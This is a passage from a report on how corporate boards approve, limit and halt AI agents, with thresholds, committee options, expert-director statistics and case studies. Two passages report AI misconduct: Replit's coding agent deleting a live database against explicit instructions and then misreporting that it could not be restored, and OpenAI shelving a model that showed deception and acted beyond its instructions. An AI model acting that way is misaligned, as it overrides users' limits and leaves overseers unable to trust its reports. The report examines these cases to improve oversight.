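- **End:** The agent stops if it gets around a limit, or if the retailer loses access to its logs. Restarting it requires a new approval.

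The thresholds are a compromise. An agent with a steady error rate of 0.3%, or 150 errors in 50,000 requests, would average three errors per sample, but chance alone would produce six or more in about one month in twelve. If its true error rate doubled, the rule would catch this in any given month only about 55% of the time. A larger sample would be more reliable but cost more to review. False alarms are tolerable because narrowing the agent's authority does little harm and is temporary. Widening it can do more damage, so it should take longer and require a decision.

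Some limits can tighten automatically. For example, Anthropic's coding agent returns to manual approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. Fixed rules will sometimes stop a good agent because of bad luck, and they will miss problems nobody foresaw. Executives should therefore be able to override them, but should record their reasons.

### What goes to the board

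IMDA's framework doesn't specify which decisions belong to the board. Reviewing every agent would make it harder for directors to notice the important ones and would delay the rest. But if the board reviewed none, managers would decide how much of the company's money an agent could be allowed to lose.

A workable rule is based on the largest loss an agent's limits allow, rather than the expected loss. The retailer's board might let executives approve any agent that could lose no more than $500,000 before someone stops it. Executives could then approve the capped refund agent, which could lose up to $250,000, but the uncapped version would need a board vote. The board should also decide on any agent that could seriously harm people in ways the retailer can't undo, however small the possible financial loss, and on any proposal to remove a cap the board relied on.

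The board also needs to know how much all the agents could lose together. Suppose the retailer has ten agents, each able to lose $250,000, and all of them run on the same AI developer's model. Each agent is within the executives' limit, but one bad update to the model could cost the retailer $2.5 million. No single proposal would show this, so someone has to add up the exposures and report the total to the directors.

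## Which directors and committees should oversee deployment

The retailer's board votes on any agent that could lose more than $500,000, and it monitors the total that all the agents could lose. The full board can do this work, or it can delegate the details to a committee, recruit a director who knows AI, hire outside advisers or train all its directors. Most boards will probably combine several of these options.

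| Arrangement | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Full board | Every director hears the same facts and can weigh them against the company's strategy | Little time for detail |
| Audit committee | Independent members who know about controls and deal directly with internal auditors | Often overloaded, and used to thinking about accounts |
| Risk committee | Can compare agents with other risks and add up the exposures | Many companies outside finance don't have one |
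| Technology committee | Has time for technical questions | May become attached to projects it helped to shape |
| Dedicated AI committee | Nobody can say AI was someone else's job | Another committee to staff, and it separates AI from security and privacy |
| Expert director | Can challenge managers' technical claims and has a vote | Colleagues may defer, and the expertise ages |
| Outside adviser | Easy to replace when the technology changes | Has no vote, and may sell the work it recommends |
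| Training for all | Any director can spot a weak proposal | Takes time and rarely goes deep |

### Choosing a committee

Nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have assigned AI oversight to a specific committee, such as audit or governance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026). In a wider sample of 3,048 US companies, ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found that only 8% disclosed any board oversight of AI. Some boards oversee AI without disclosing it, so 8% is a minimum.

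Technology committees are spreading slowly. *Questions for Boards on Emerging Technologies* (2026) cites EY's finding that 17% of S&P 500 boards have one, up from 10% in 2018. EY also found that most companies have instead expanded the role of an existing committee, usually audit. Committees devoted to AI are rarer. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* cites an NACD report in which 6% of boards had one. IBM's survey, conducted outside the US, put the figure at 26%.

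A new committee takes up directors' time. *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (Jones, 2025) reports that most US boards have eight to 12 directors and three or four committees. If the retailer has eight independent directors and four committees of four, each director holds two seats on average. A fifth committee of the same size would raise that to two and a half.

The case for a technology committee rests mostly on directors' own accounts. Almost all of the 12 directors interviewed for *Digitally Savvy Boards*, Woerner's briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, favoured such committees. One said a new committee had raised the share of time the full board spends on technology strategy from perhaps 20% to 40%. But that committee also exists to help the company explore new growth, and members who look for ways to use agents may be reluctant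 to refuse a deployment.

The audit committee seems the better choice for the refund agent. Internal auditors usually report to it, and they can check the monthly sample of 1,000 decisions and bring the results to directors without going through customer service. A bank would probably use its risk committee. A dedicated committee makes more sense where a failure could kill people or end the company. It is better to create one early; Boeing's board set up its safety committee only after two fatal crashes.

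### How many directors know AI

The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) reports that the share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed AI expertise rose from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025, while the share with disclosed technology expertise rose from 20% to 51%. In a survey of 130 executives for the same research, 23% called their board highly fluent in AI.

MSCI, which sells stock indexes and governance ratings to investors, found an AI expert on 25% of boards in mid-2025. This figure counts boards, while the 2.7% figure counts directors. If every board had ten members and no two experts sat together, 2.7% of directors would put an expert on 27% of boards. Another count, which Axios cites without naming its source, found AI expertise on 13% of S&P 500 boards. Definitions probably explain much of the difference between the two board counts, since a company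 can describe the same person as an expert in AI or in technology.

Boards that want an AI specialist may struggle to find a seat for one. Spencer Stuart (2026), a recruiter of directors, reports that 24% of new S&P 500 directors had never served on a public company's board, down from 34% in 2024. About a third of these first-time directors were financial executives. People who have spent their careers building AI systems are likely to be first-time directors too, so they compete for fewer places. Boards also don't seem very keen to recruit them. Directors in PwC's survey valued cultural fit far more than specialised expertise, and only 21% of the executives in the Conference Board's survey said their company planned to add directors with AI or technology expertise.

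### MSCI's five tests

An AI expert can sit on a board without having much effect on it. In *Enhancing AI Governance*, Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood checked for this problem at 1,120 large and mid-sized companies in developed countries. The share of boards with an AI expert rose from 15% at the end of 2021 to 25% in mid-2025, but only 14% of boards in mid-2025 had an expert who passed all five of MSCI's tests.

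| Test | How a director passes | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Substantial professional experience or an advanced degree in AI | The knowledge may be out of date |
| Independence | No ties to management or to interests such as a controlling owner | A friendship with the chief executive |
| Motivation | Owns at least $150,000 of the company's shares, or the company has a share-ownership policy for directors | Directors in Europe are less often paid in shares |
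| Bandwidth | Sits on fewer than four boards | A demanding full-time job |
| Empowerment | Leads the board, or sits on its audit, pay, governance, nomination or risk committee | A committee member may never speak |

The first four tests come from a 2015 model by the management researchers Hambrick, Misangyi and Park. They argued that a director needs all four qualities to monitor managers well, because a serious weakness in one limits the value of the rest. An independent expert with no time to read the papers will not catch many problems. MSCI added empowerment and kept the same logic, so a director who fails one test fails overall. In support of the original model, Tufford and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hasija and others, which found less misconduct at companies whose lead independent director had all four qualities. This is not strong evidence of cause, because well-run companies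 may also be better at choosing lead directors.

Tufford and colleagues' figures suggest that most boards with AI expertise have integrated it, although they conclude the opposite. If 25% of boards have an expert and 14% have one who passes every test, then 56% of the boards with experts meet MSCI's standard. At the start of the period, the figures were 15% and 8%, so 53% of the boards with experts met it. More boards recruited experts, and roughly the same proportion of those boards had one in a useful position.

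Experts failed the empowerment test more often than any other, which may partly reflect how MSCI defines empowerment. An expert on the pay committee passes, but one who sits only on a technology committee fails unless that committee also handles risk. Yet the board may discuss agents in the technology committee.

The count of experts is also rough. OpenAI's GPT-5 model classified directors using their published biographies, and its classifications matched those of MSCI's analysts in 97% of 254 cases. But experts are so rare that 254 biographies would contain about six on average, so a program that called nobody an expert would also agree with the analysts about 97% of the time. MSCI could not find biographies for 21% of directors and counted them all as non-experts.

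More importantly, the five tests measure a director's position, and MSCI did not examine any decisions. A director who passes all five could still approve the refund agent after one demonstration, while one who fails for lack of a committee seat could persuade the board to demand a proper pilot. Investors who discussed the study with MSCI in April 2026 said similarly that a director may hold a committee seat without influencing the committee. They also suggested judging a board's oversight against how aggressively the company deploys AI. That would be an improvement, because a company with one meeting summariser needs less from its directors than one with ten agents that move money.

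### AI-savvy boards and profits

The most quoted argument for recruiting expert directors, from Woerner's briefing, is that companies with such directors earn more. MIT CISR studied 28,779 directors at 2,788 listed US companies, each with more than $1 billion in revenue, and searched their biographies for 162 words connected with AI and other new technologies. It called a board digitally and AI savvy if at least three directors qualified, and 26% of boards met that standard. Their companies' return on equity (profit divided by shareholders' capital) averaged 10.9 percentage points above the industry average, while the other companies averaged 3.8 points below it.

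The second number adds almost nothing to the first. Deviations from an average have to balance out, so if 26% of companies are 10.9 points above it, the other 74% must be about 3.8 points below:

0.26 × 10.9 ≈ 0.74 × 3.8 ≈ 2.8

Later accounts make the finding sound stronger. The title of Weill, Woerner and Banner's journal article on the same research, *AI-Savvy Boards Drive Superior Performance*, implies that the correlation is causal. Axios reports that companies with AI-literate directors outperform their peers, but leaves out the threshold of three such directors. In CISR's 2019 research, companies with only one or two digitally savvy directors performed no better than those with none, so even taken at face value, the work gives little support for hiring just one expert.

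The correlation could easily arise without savvy directors improving performance. Successful companies attract sought-after directors more easily, and the companies with savvy boards were already much larger, with market values averaging $15.5 billion above their industry's. A company can also raise its return on equity by borrowing to buy back its own shares. The biographies and the financial results cover the same period, from 2021 to early 2024, so the comparison doesn't show which came first.

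The measure's history is another reason for caution. When CISR applied its 2019 word list to companies in 2024, 72% of boards qualified and the link with performance had disappeared. It returned when CISR updated the list. Woerner infers that older digital skills have become standard and the advantage has moved to newer ones. That is possible, but the same thing would happen if prosperous companies tend to have directors whose biographies use the latest vocabulary. CISR could test this by keeping the 2024 list fixed and checking whether it predicts later profits. A better test would compare companies that lost an expert director through sudden illness or death with similar companies that didn't, because those losses have little to do with how the business was doing.

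Expertise may still be useful. The study measures company-wide profits during a period when few companies had agents, so it provides very little evidence about whether boards with expertise approve better agents.

### Relying on one expert

A lone expert can make the rest of the board less careful. Tufford and colleagues cite the legal scholars Shapira and Nili, who argue that directors may defer to a specialist colleague and stop checking for themselves. Pernell and colleagues suggest that something similar happened at banks that appointed a chief risk officer.

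Suppose a proposal for an agent contains a serious flaw, and each of ten directors has a 20% chance of noticing it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Now an expert with a 70% chance of noticing replaces one of the ten directors. If the other nine keep checking, the board's chance rises to 96%. If they leave the checking to the expert, the chance falls to 70%, which is lower than it was without the expert.

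However, directors rarely judge independently. If all ten have read the same management briefing, they are likely to miss whatever it leaves out, and together they may do little better than one director's 20%. In that case, the expert raises the board's chance of catching the flaw to 70% even if everyone defers. Deloitte found that 77% of boards learn about AI from management briefings, which suggests that many boards are closer to this case. They should probably still have an expert, but manage the danger of deference carefully. The chair can ask the other directors for their views first, or have the expert send out questions before the meeting and hold back any conclusions.

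Having several experts also helps. One board chair told MIT CISR that one digitally savvy director had made little difference and two had mostly talked to each other, but with three, "digital became part of every board conversation". But three is a lot on a board of ten, and a retailer also needs directors who know about shops, property and finance.

Expert directors may have interests of their own. Güner, Malmendier and Tate's *Financial Expertise of Directors* (2008) found that companies borrowed more after commercial bankers joined their boards. The extra money went mainly to companies with good credit but poor investment opportunities, which suited lenders better than shareholders. Companies with investment bankers on their boards had larger bond issues and made worse acquisitions. This suggests that expert directors do influence decisions, though not always for the better. An AI expert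 who used to work for a vendor, or who still owns its shares, might likewise favor deploying an agent too often. MSCI's independence test mainly covers ties to management and controlling owners, so the retailer should ask about ties to vendors separately.

An outside adviser avoids some of these problems. The board can hire one adviser for a large decision and another for the next, which helps because knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. The adviser should report to the directors and shouldn't be allowed to bid on installing the agent. But advisers see only what the company shows them, and they will have left if the agent's error rate rises later.

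Several of the investors MSCI consulted thought the minimum level of AI knowledge across the whole board might matter more than having a specialist. Boards usually raise that level through training, but Axios cites NACD's finding that only 17% had a plan for educating directors about AI. In Deloitte's survey, 39% of boards reported that directors had taken outside courses in the past six months. To oversee the refund agent, directors need to understand what a pilot without errors can prove and how much the agent could lose within its limits, but not how the model works. They would probably learn this better by spending an afternoon working through one real proposal than by taking a general course on AI.

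### When the chief executive can ask an AI

Even knowledgeable directors depend on the chief executive to bring them problems. The theoretical paper *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025, revised August 2026) examines what happens when the chief executive can take a problem to an AI instead.

In one model, a chief executive finds a possible deal and tries to assess it. A chief executive who can't assess it may ask the board, which gives good advice. But asking reveals a weakness, and an independent board may respond by finding a replacement. Shareholders would like a board that is free to dismiss a weak chief executive, but they also want the chief executive to ask for help, so they choose a friendlier board than they would otherwise like.

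Suppose a successful deal is worth $100 million. Under the paper's example values, the chief executive earns a $4 million bonus if the deal succeeds and values keeping the job at $4.8 million. The board's help works 60% of the time, so it is worth 0.6 × $4 million = $2.4 million to a chief executive who is stuck. The expected loss from asking for help is $4.8 million times the chance of dismissal, so the chief executive will ask only if that chance is 50% or less.

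Now the chief executive gets an AI that can solve 20% of the problems they can't. A chief executive who says nothing to the board still has a 20% chance of the bonus, so the board's help adds only 40 percentage points. If the bonus stayed the same, the chief executive would accept a dismissal risk of up to 33%. But the bonus falls to about $3.3 million, because a chief executive with a safer job needs less pay to make the effort, and this lowers the limit to 28%.

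| Situation | Bonus | What the board's help adds | Highest dismissal risk at which the chief executive still asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $4.0 million | 60 points | 50% |
| AI solves some problems alone | $3.3 million | 40 points | 28% |
| AI also improves the chief executive's own judgement | $2.7 million | 40 points | 23% |
| AI also raises the board's success rate to 80% | $2.7 million | 60 points | 34% |

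The last row applies the paper's formula, assuming that AI improves the board's advice as much as it improves the chief executive's alternative. The board still has to be friendlier than it was before AI, because the bonus is smaller. Ferreira and Li find that the effect reverses only if AI improves the board's advice considerably more than it improves the alternative.

In the model, the chief executive still brings every unsolved problem to the board, so the availability of AI alone weakens the board, even if nobody uses AI as a substitute for its advice. The modeled company's value falls if AI only replaces the board's advice, but rises if AI makes the chief executive more capable, because that gain exceeds the loss from having a friendlier board.

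Jørgensen (2026) takes a more hopeful view in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, arguing that AI is starting to strengthen boards by letting directors analyse and question more, which narrows the information gap between them and executives. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells products to boards. The article also notes that nearly half of public companies have yet to formally enable AI in board work.

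Ferreira and Li consider this possibility and find that using AI to help the board discover problems by itself makes no difference, because in their model shareholders have already chosen a board friendly enough for the chief executive to report everything. The two views therefore differ mainly over how much managers already tell directors. The survey evidence supports Jørgensen here, since 82% of the directors PwC surveyed saw room to improve the materials they receive. But an AI tool that summarises board papers can't reveal what managers left out of them. To learn that, directors would need a source that managers don't edit, such as the refund agent's logs or customers' complaints.

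The model also treats the board as one person who can solve any problem given enough time, which is a poor description of most boards when the problem is an AI agent. If AI gives better advice than the board, as may already be true on technical questions, the chief executive has no reason to consult the board. The model predicts friendlier boards, lower pay and fewer dismissals as chief executives adopt AI, but researchers have not yet tested these predictions against data.

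Even so, the basic conflict applies to agents. If the head of customer service has doubts about the refund agent but expects the board to blame whoever raises them, it is safer to ask a chatbot than the board. One remedy is to let executives discuss such doubts with an adviser or director who has no say over their pay or job. MSCI's empowerment test instead gives an expert credit for sitting on the pay committee, which brings influence but may also lead executives to tell the expert less.

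### Evidence from banks

No study has yet compared the AI agents approved by different kinds of board committees. The closest evidence comes from banks, where risk committees have existed for longer and researchers can measure losses. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli scored large US banks on the strength and independence of their risk management. Banks scored higher if, for example, the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives, or the board's risk committee met often or included an independent member with banking experience. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and were less exposed to extreme losses.

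A cautious bank might both pay its risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans, so the score may partly measure caution. Balasubramanyan and colleagues came closer to isolating the causal effect by studying banks that the Dodd-Frank Act forced to change, and they found no clear effect from having a committee or a risk officer. Committees and risk officers may help only if they have real power, or only at banks that wanted them. In either case, an AI committee created mainly for disclosure would probably do little good.

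The evidence from banks applies only partly to agents. Banks have decades of data on bad loans and regulators who inspect their controls, while a retailer may have a year of logs and no inspector. Ellul and Yerramilli also scored committees and risk officers together, so their result doesn't show what a committee achieves without a powerful executive. A retailer therefore can't infer the size of the effect from banks, but the study does suggest that its audit committee should have at least one member who understands the refund operation, regular private meetings with the security chief and internal auditors, and the power to block a higher payment cap.

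Internal auditors can review past approvals for test results or objections that never reached the committee and would have changed its decision. If they often find them, the committee needs better information more than it needs another expert.

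## Disclosed decisions to launch, limit or withdraw autonomous systems

Outsiders rarely see a company's approval records. They learn about a decision when the company announces it, a regulator publishes a filing, or a customer sues, as one did over Air Canada's chatbot. Six cases from 2023 to 2026 show at least part of how leaders decided to stop or limit an autonomous system.

Public cases over-represent failures and reversals. Suppose 1,000 companies deploy a refund agent and 50 deployments go badly. If half of the bad ones reach the news but only 1% of the good ones do, a reader will see 25 failures and about ten successes, and may conclude that most agents fail even though 95% of them work. Companies that turn an agent down before launch usually have nothing to announce, so the public rarely hears about sound decisions not to launch. These cases therefore can't be used to estimate how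 often agents fail, but they can show how companies decide to stop a deployment.

News reports also reveal little about whether a company's response worked. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) sorted the responses in 6,893 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, using one news article for each entry. They warn that a reported response may be only a promise, and that their categories don't show whether anyone carried it out or whether it reduced harm. IBM's count of companies that changed their AI policy after an incident has the same weakness.

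| Case | Signal | Time until the company changed course | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank's voice bot, 2025 | Staff reported more calls, not fewer | About a month | The bank, during a dispute with a union |
| Klarna's customer service, 2024–2025 | Lower quality | About 15 months | The company, as its chief executive explained |
| Replit's coding agent, 2025 | A customer's live database vanished | Days | The vendor |
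| Cruise's driverless cars, 2023 | A car dragged a pedestrian | 24 days | A regulator, then Cruise |
| Waymo on freeways, May 2026 | Seven cars entered closed lanes | One day | An internal safety committee |
| Waymo on freeways, autumn 2026 | Eleven incidents in closed lanes | About six weeks | A regulator, then Waymo |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Safety tests | Before release | OpenAI |

In none of these cases is it publicly clear what the board of directors knew or decided.

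### Customer service at Commonwealth Bank and Klarna

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The employees' union said that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank cancelled the cuts but kept the bot. It apologised and admitted that it had not considered everything relevant when it judged the jobs unnecessary.

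A rough calculation before the announcement would have raised doubts about the cuts. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 fewer calls a week would save about 333 hours, the work of nine people on a 37.5-hour week. For the bot to replace 45 people, each call would have had to last about 50 minutes. The bank may have had other reasons to think it needed fewer staff, but the reduction in calls alone could not justify the cuts.

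The people answering the phones had the relevant information from the start, but it changed the decision only after a union and a tribunal became involved. This suggests that the executives either didn't ask for it or didn't believe it. Before approving such cuts, an executive could ask how many calls still reach staff and how much overtime they are working.

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time employees and that customers were as satisfied with it as with staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human.

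Klarna kept the assistant, so the change was closer to a correction than to the reversal that headlines described. Later in 2025, the company said the assistant was doing the work of more than 800 employees. Siemiatkowski did not publish the evidence that had changed his mind, and the early satisfaction scores would not have revealed a problem with difficult cases. For example, if an assistant scored 4.5 out of 5 on the 95% of chats that are simple and 2.5 on the rest, its average would be 4.4. If staff also averaged 4.4, a company that compared only the averages would miss that one customer in 20 was getting poor service from the assistant.

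### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives, after he had told it to make no further changes. It then wrongly reported that he couldn't restore the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Within days he announced that the product would keep live databases separate from test ones and offer a mode in which the agent could only plan.

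The public account comes mostly from Lemkin's posts and Masad's replies. Lemkin was experimenting on his own, so the case is not evidence of how companies approve agents. It illustrates the danger of a limit that exists only as an instruction, which IMDA warns against. If the databases had been separate, the agent could not have reached the live records even if it ignored Lemkin. Replit could have separated them earlier, but did so only after a customer complained in public.

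### Cruise after the crash

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise's leaders handled the crash, and Cruise published the firm's report in January 2024.

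More than 100 Cruise employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. The company planned to play a video of the crash and let the officials see the dragging for themselves. In some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also kept giving reporters an account that omitted the dragging. On October 24 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise paused driverless rides nationwide two days later.

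Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that leaders intended to deceive. The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, which is a reason to treat its findings with caution. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash. By then the chief executive had resigned and the company had dismissed nine other executives. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

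Cruise's leaders had the signal within hours and had the authority to stop the cars, so slow reporting and lack of authority don't explain the delay. Popchanovska and colleagues describe Leveson's theory of accidents, STAMP, in which safety depends on each level of control getting accurate feedback from the level below. Cruise gave its regulator poor feedback, and the regulator responded by stopping everything. The law firm's report is mainly about executives and the staff who dealt with officials and journalists, and has much less on what directors asked them.

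### Waymo's freeway restrictions

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has left a more detailed record, because US rules require a company that recalls vehicles to explain how it reached the decision. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the company's Field Safety Committee and Safety Board. The committee restricts where the cars may drive, and the board decides on recalls. The Safety Board appears to be a management group, and the filing doesn't mention the directors of Waymo or Alphabet.

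| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars drive past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix |
| April 20 | The Field Safety Committee starts reviewing these events, and restricts freeway driving until it has new precautions in place |
| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| May 19 | The committee restricts freeway driving until engineers find and address the causes |
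| June 1 | The Safety Board asks for more information |
| June 8 | The Safety Board decides on a recall |
| June 16 | Waymo begins updating the software |
| June 25 | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| November 9 | Another three |
| November 11 | California's DMV bars Waymo from the state's freeways |

In May, Waymo's committee acted a day after the cars entered the closed lanes, before anyone knew the cause. The recall decision took another 20 days, but the delay mattered less because the cars were already off the freeways. Other companies can likewise let one group impose a temporary stop while another takes longer to decide on the permanent remedy.

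Waymo responded more slowly in 2025 when its cars improperly passed stopped school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, the company knew of 12 citations between September 25 and November 14, and its software fix began reaching cars on November 5. Waymo's Safety Board decided to issue a recall on December 2, about two weeks after the update was complete. The factors it considered included how often human drivers pass school buses improperly. That comparison is sensible for judging overall safety, but it doesn't settle whether a known fault is acceptable.

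The freeway fix also did not last. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) draws its account of the autumn incidents from a new recall of 4,488 vehicles. On November 5, three cars entered a closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing freeway traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports the DMV's reasoning that cars kept entering active construction zones despite the restrictions and corrections that followed May 18.

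Of the 13 incidents in April and May, 12 happened on two days, because cars with the same software made the same mistake at the same closures. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is a poor description of the year's pattern, though they involved no injuries or collisions. Waymo evidently recognised that the failures were shared, since it also paused freeway rides outside California, where the DMV's order didn't apply. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the company as saying it wanted to "evaluate our performance".

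That wider pause came after the DMV's order. It is not clear why Waymo's own committee, which took a day to respond in May, did not stop freeway rides in October. The timing of the incidents may partly explain this. Seven cars in one night is hard to ignore, but if the eight incidents up to November 6 include the three cars near Burlingame, the other five were spread over about five weeks. A committee that reviews such incidents one at a time can find a separate explanation for each.

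Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reports that Waymo filed two recalls in the same month. One concerned closed lanes, and the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had fixed before it filed the recall.

### What the crash figures leave out

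Waymo's overall safety record is good. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse, than human drivers in similar conditions.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's vehicles crashed less often than human drivers. They had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

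These figures are compatible with the DMV's decision. None of the autumn incidents ended in a collision, so they would not count toward a crash rate, no matter how close a car came to a construction worker. The averages also cover many miles on ordinary streets, where cars rarely encounter closed freeway lanes. The software keeps changing, as the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer pointed out to Sataua, so a years-long record may not describe the current version.

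Stopping only the freeway rides keeps most of the safety benefit, because Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on other roads. The serious argument against stopping them is that, if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways overall, passengers would move into more dangerous vehicles, which could cause more injuries than it prevents. Testing that would require crash rates for freeways alone, which the overall figures don't provide, and Waymo had offered the public freeway rides in California for only about a year.

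The DMV treated Cruise more harshly than Waymo, suspending all its driverless permits. Waymo's greater openness may have helped it, but a Cruise car had also seriously injured someone, so the two cases can't show how much a company gains by being candid.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October 2026, before any customer could use it. The company confirmed a Wall Street Journal report of the cancellation on September 28, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

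The second fault matters most to a company buying an agent. GPT-6 Astra had no failures in OpenAI's earlier test for this fault. The two sets of tests may have differed, but a good result for one version evidently didn't guarantee a good result for the next. The retailer's vendor might have moved to GPT-6.1 as a routine update. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, a careful buyer would have asked how it did on the tests that GPT-6.1 had failed.

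Jain explained the reasons, but it is less clear who made the final decision. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. That committee may have ordered the cancellation, approved it or only heard about it, and the board's role would be different in each case. If safety staff can stop a launch, the directors' main job is to protect that authority, but if only the committee can, it has to receive the test results before the launch date creates pressure to approve.

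OpenAI gave up a planned product, which is better evidence of a working process than a promise in a policy, but this is a single case. Developers may never disclose that they cancelled an unannounced model, and they have even less reason to disclose that they released one despite poor results.

### Who can stop a release at an AI developer

Written policies only partly explain how companies decide whether to deploy autonomous AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the documents in which 12 AI developers explain how they handle catastrophic risks. It scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

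Many of the frameworks don't make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. Most say that the company "may consider" a major step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate", so executives can do almost anything and still comply. The median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic described a similar position in detail. Seven developers scored 0% on involving internal auditors. Even where roles are clearer, management can keep the final decision. Anthropic's policy in 2025 left it to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", who would inform the board.

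All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. This makes a statement like OpenAI's hard to judge, because outsiders can't tell how far a model fell short of the company's standard or whether that standard has changed. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. Several developers also measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry even if every company keeps its commitments.

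The scores are based on documents, and a developer may be more careful in practice than its documents show. A company also gets credit for having a commitment, whether or not it is a good one. But the developers could improve most easily on governance. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every governance criterion would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. To do so, it would mostly need to name who decides, who can object and who checks, which requires no new science.

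California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, after the study. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. It is unclear what counts as a violation, and vague commitments are harder to violate than precise ones. The law may therefore encourage developers to keep their commitments but also to make weaker ones.

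### Stopping and starting again

How quickly a company stopped its system depended heavily on whether someone could act before knowing the cause of the problem. Waymo's committee could do that in May. Commonwealth Bank's phone staff knew about the problem but had no say in the decision. Cruise's executives could have acted, but they concentrated on how to present the crash. The retailer's stop rules should therefore let the employee on duty suspend the refund agent as soon as they suspect a problem, and the cause can be investigated afterwards.

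To catch problems that build up slowly, the retailer could also restrict the agent after three similar incidents in 30 days, even if each one looks minor and has its own explanation. Such a rule would probably have taken Waymo's cars off freeways in October. It would also cause some unnecessary stops, but these are tolerable if the restriction covers only the task where the incidents occurred.

Deciding when to restart is harder. Waymo lifted its April restriction once new precautions were in place, and a month later its cars entered closed lanes in a different way. The June recall addressed that failure, and every driverless car had the new software by June 29. According to the filing, freeway driving began to resume on June 25, though Sataua dates the gradual return of rides to late July. The first incident in the new recall occurred on October 1. If there were no such incidents over the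 summer, the fix would have appeared to work for two or three months.

This result casts doubt on the retailer's rule, which lets executives consider a higher limit after three good months. Time without an incident is a poor measure when the difficult situation is rare. It is better to count how many times the system has met that situation and handled it correctly. By the rule of three, a driverless car company would need about 3,000 closures without an error to be confident that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000. It could reach that number faster by sending cars with safety drivers to known closures. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV says the restriction will stay until Waymo shows that its corrections work, but has given no timetable.

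The same applies to refunds. Suppose the agent mishandles orders paid partly with a gift card, which make up one request in 500. The retailer receives about 100 of these a month, but its random audit of 1,000 decisions will include only about two. Three clean audits would cover about six gift card orders and provide almost no evidence that the fix worked. To be confident that the error rate on these orders is below 1%, the retailer would have to check about 300 of them. It could check every one for three months, or test the agent on old gift card orders before letting it decide new ones.

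## What directors' duties require

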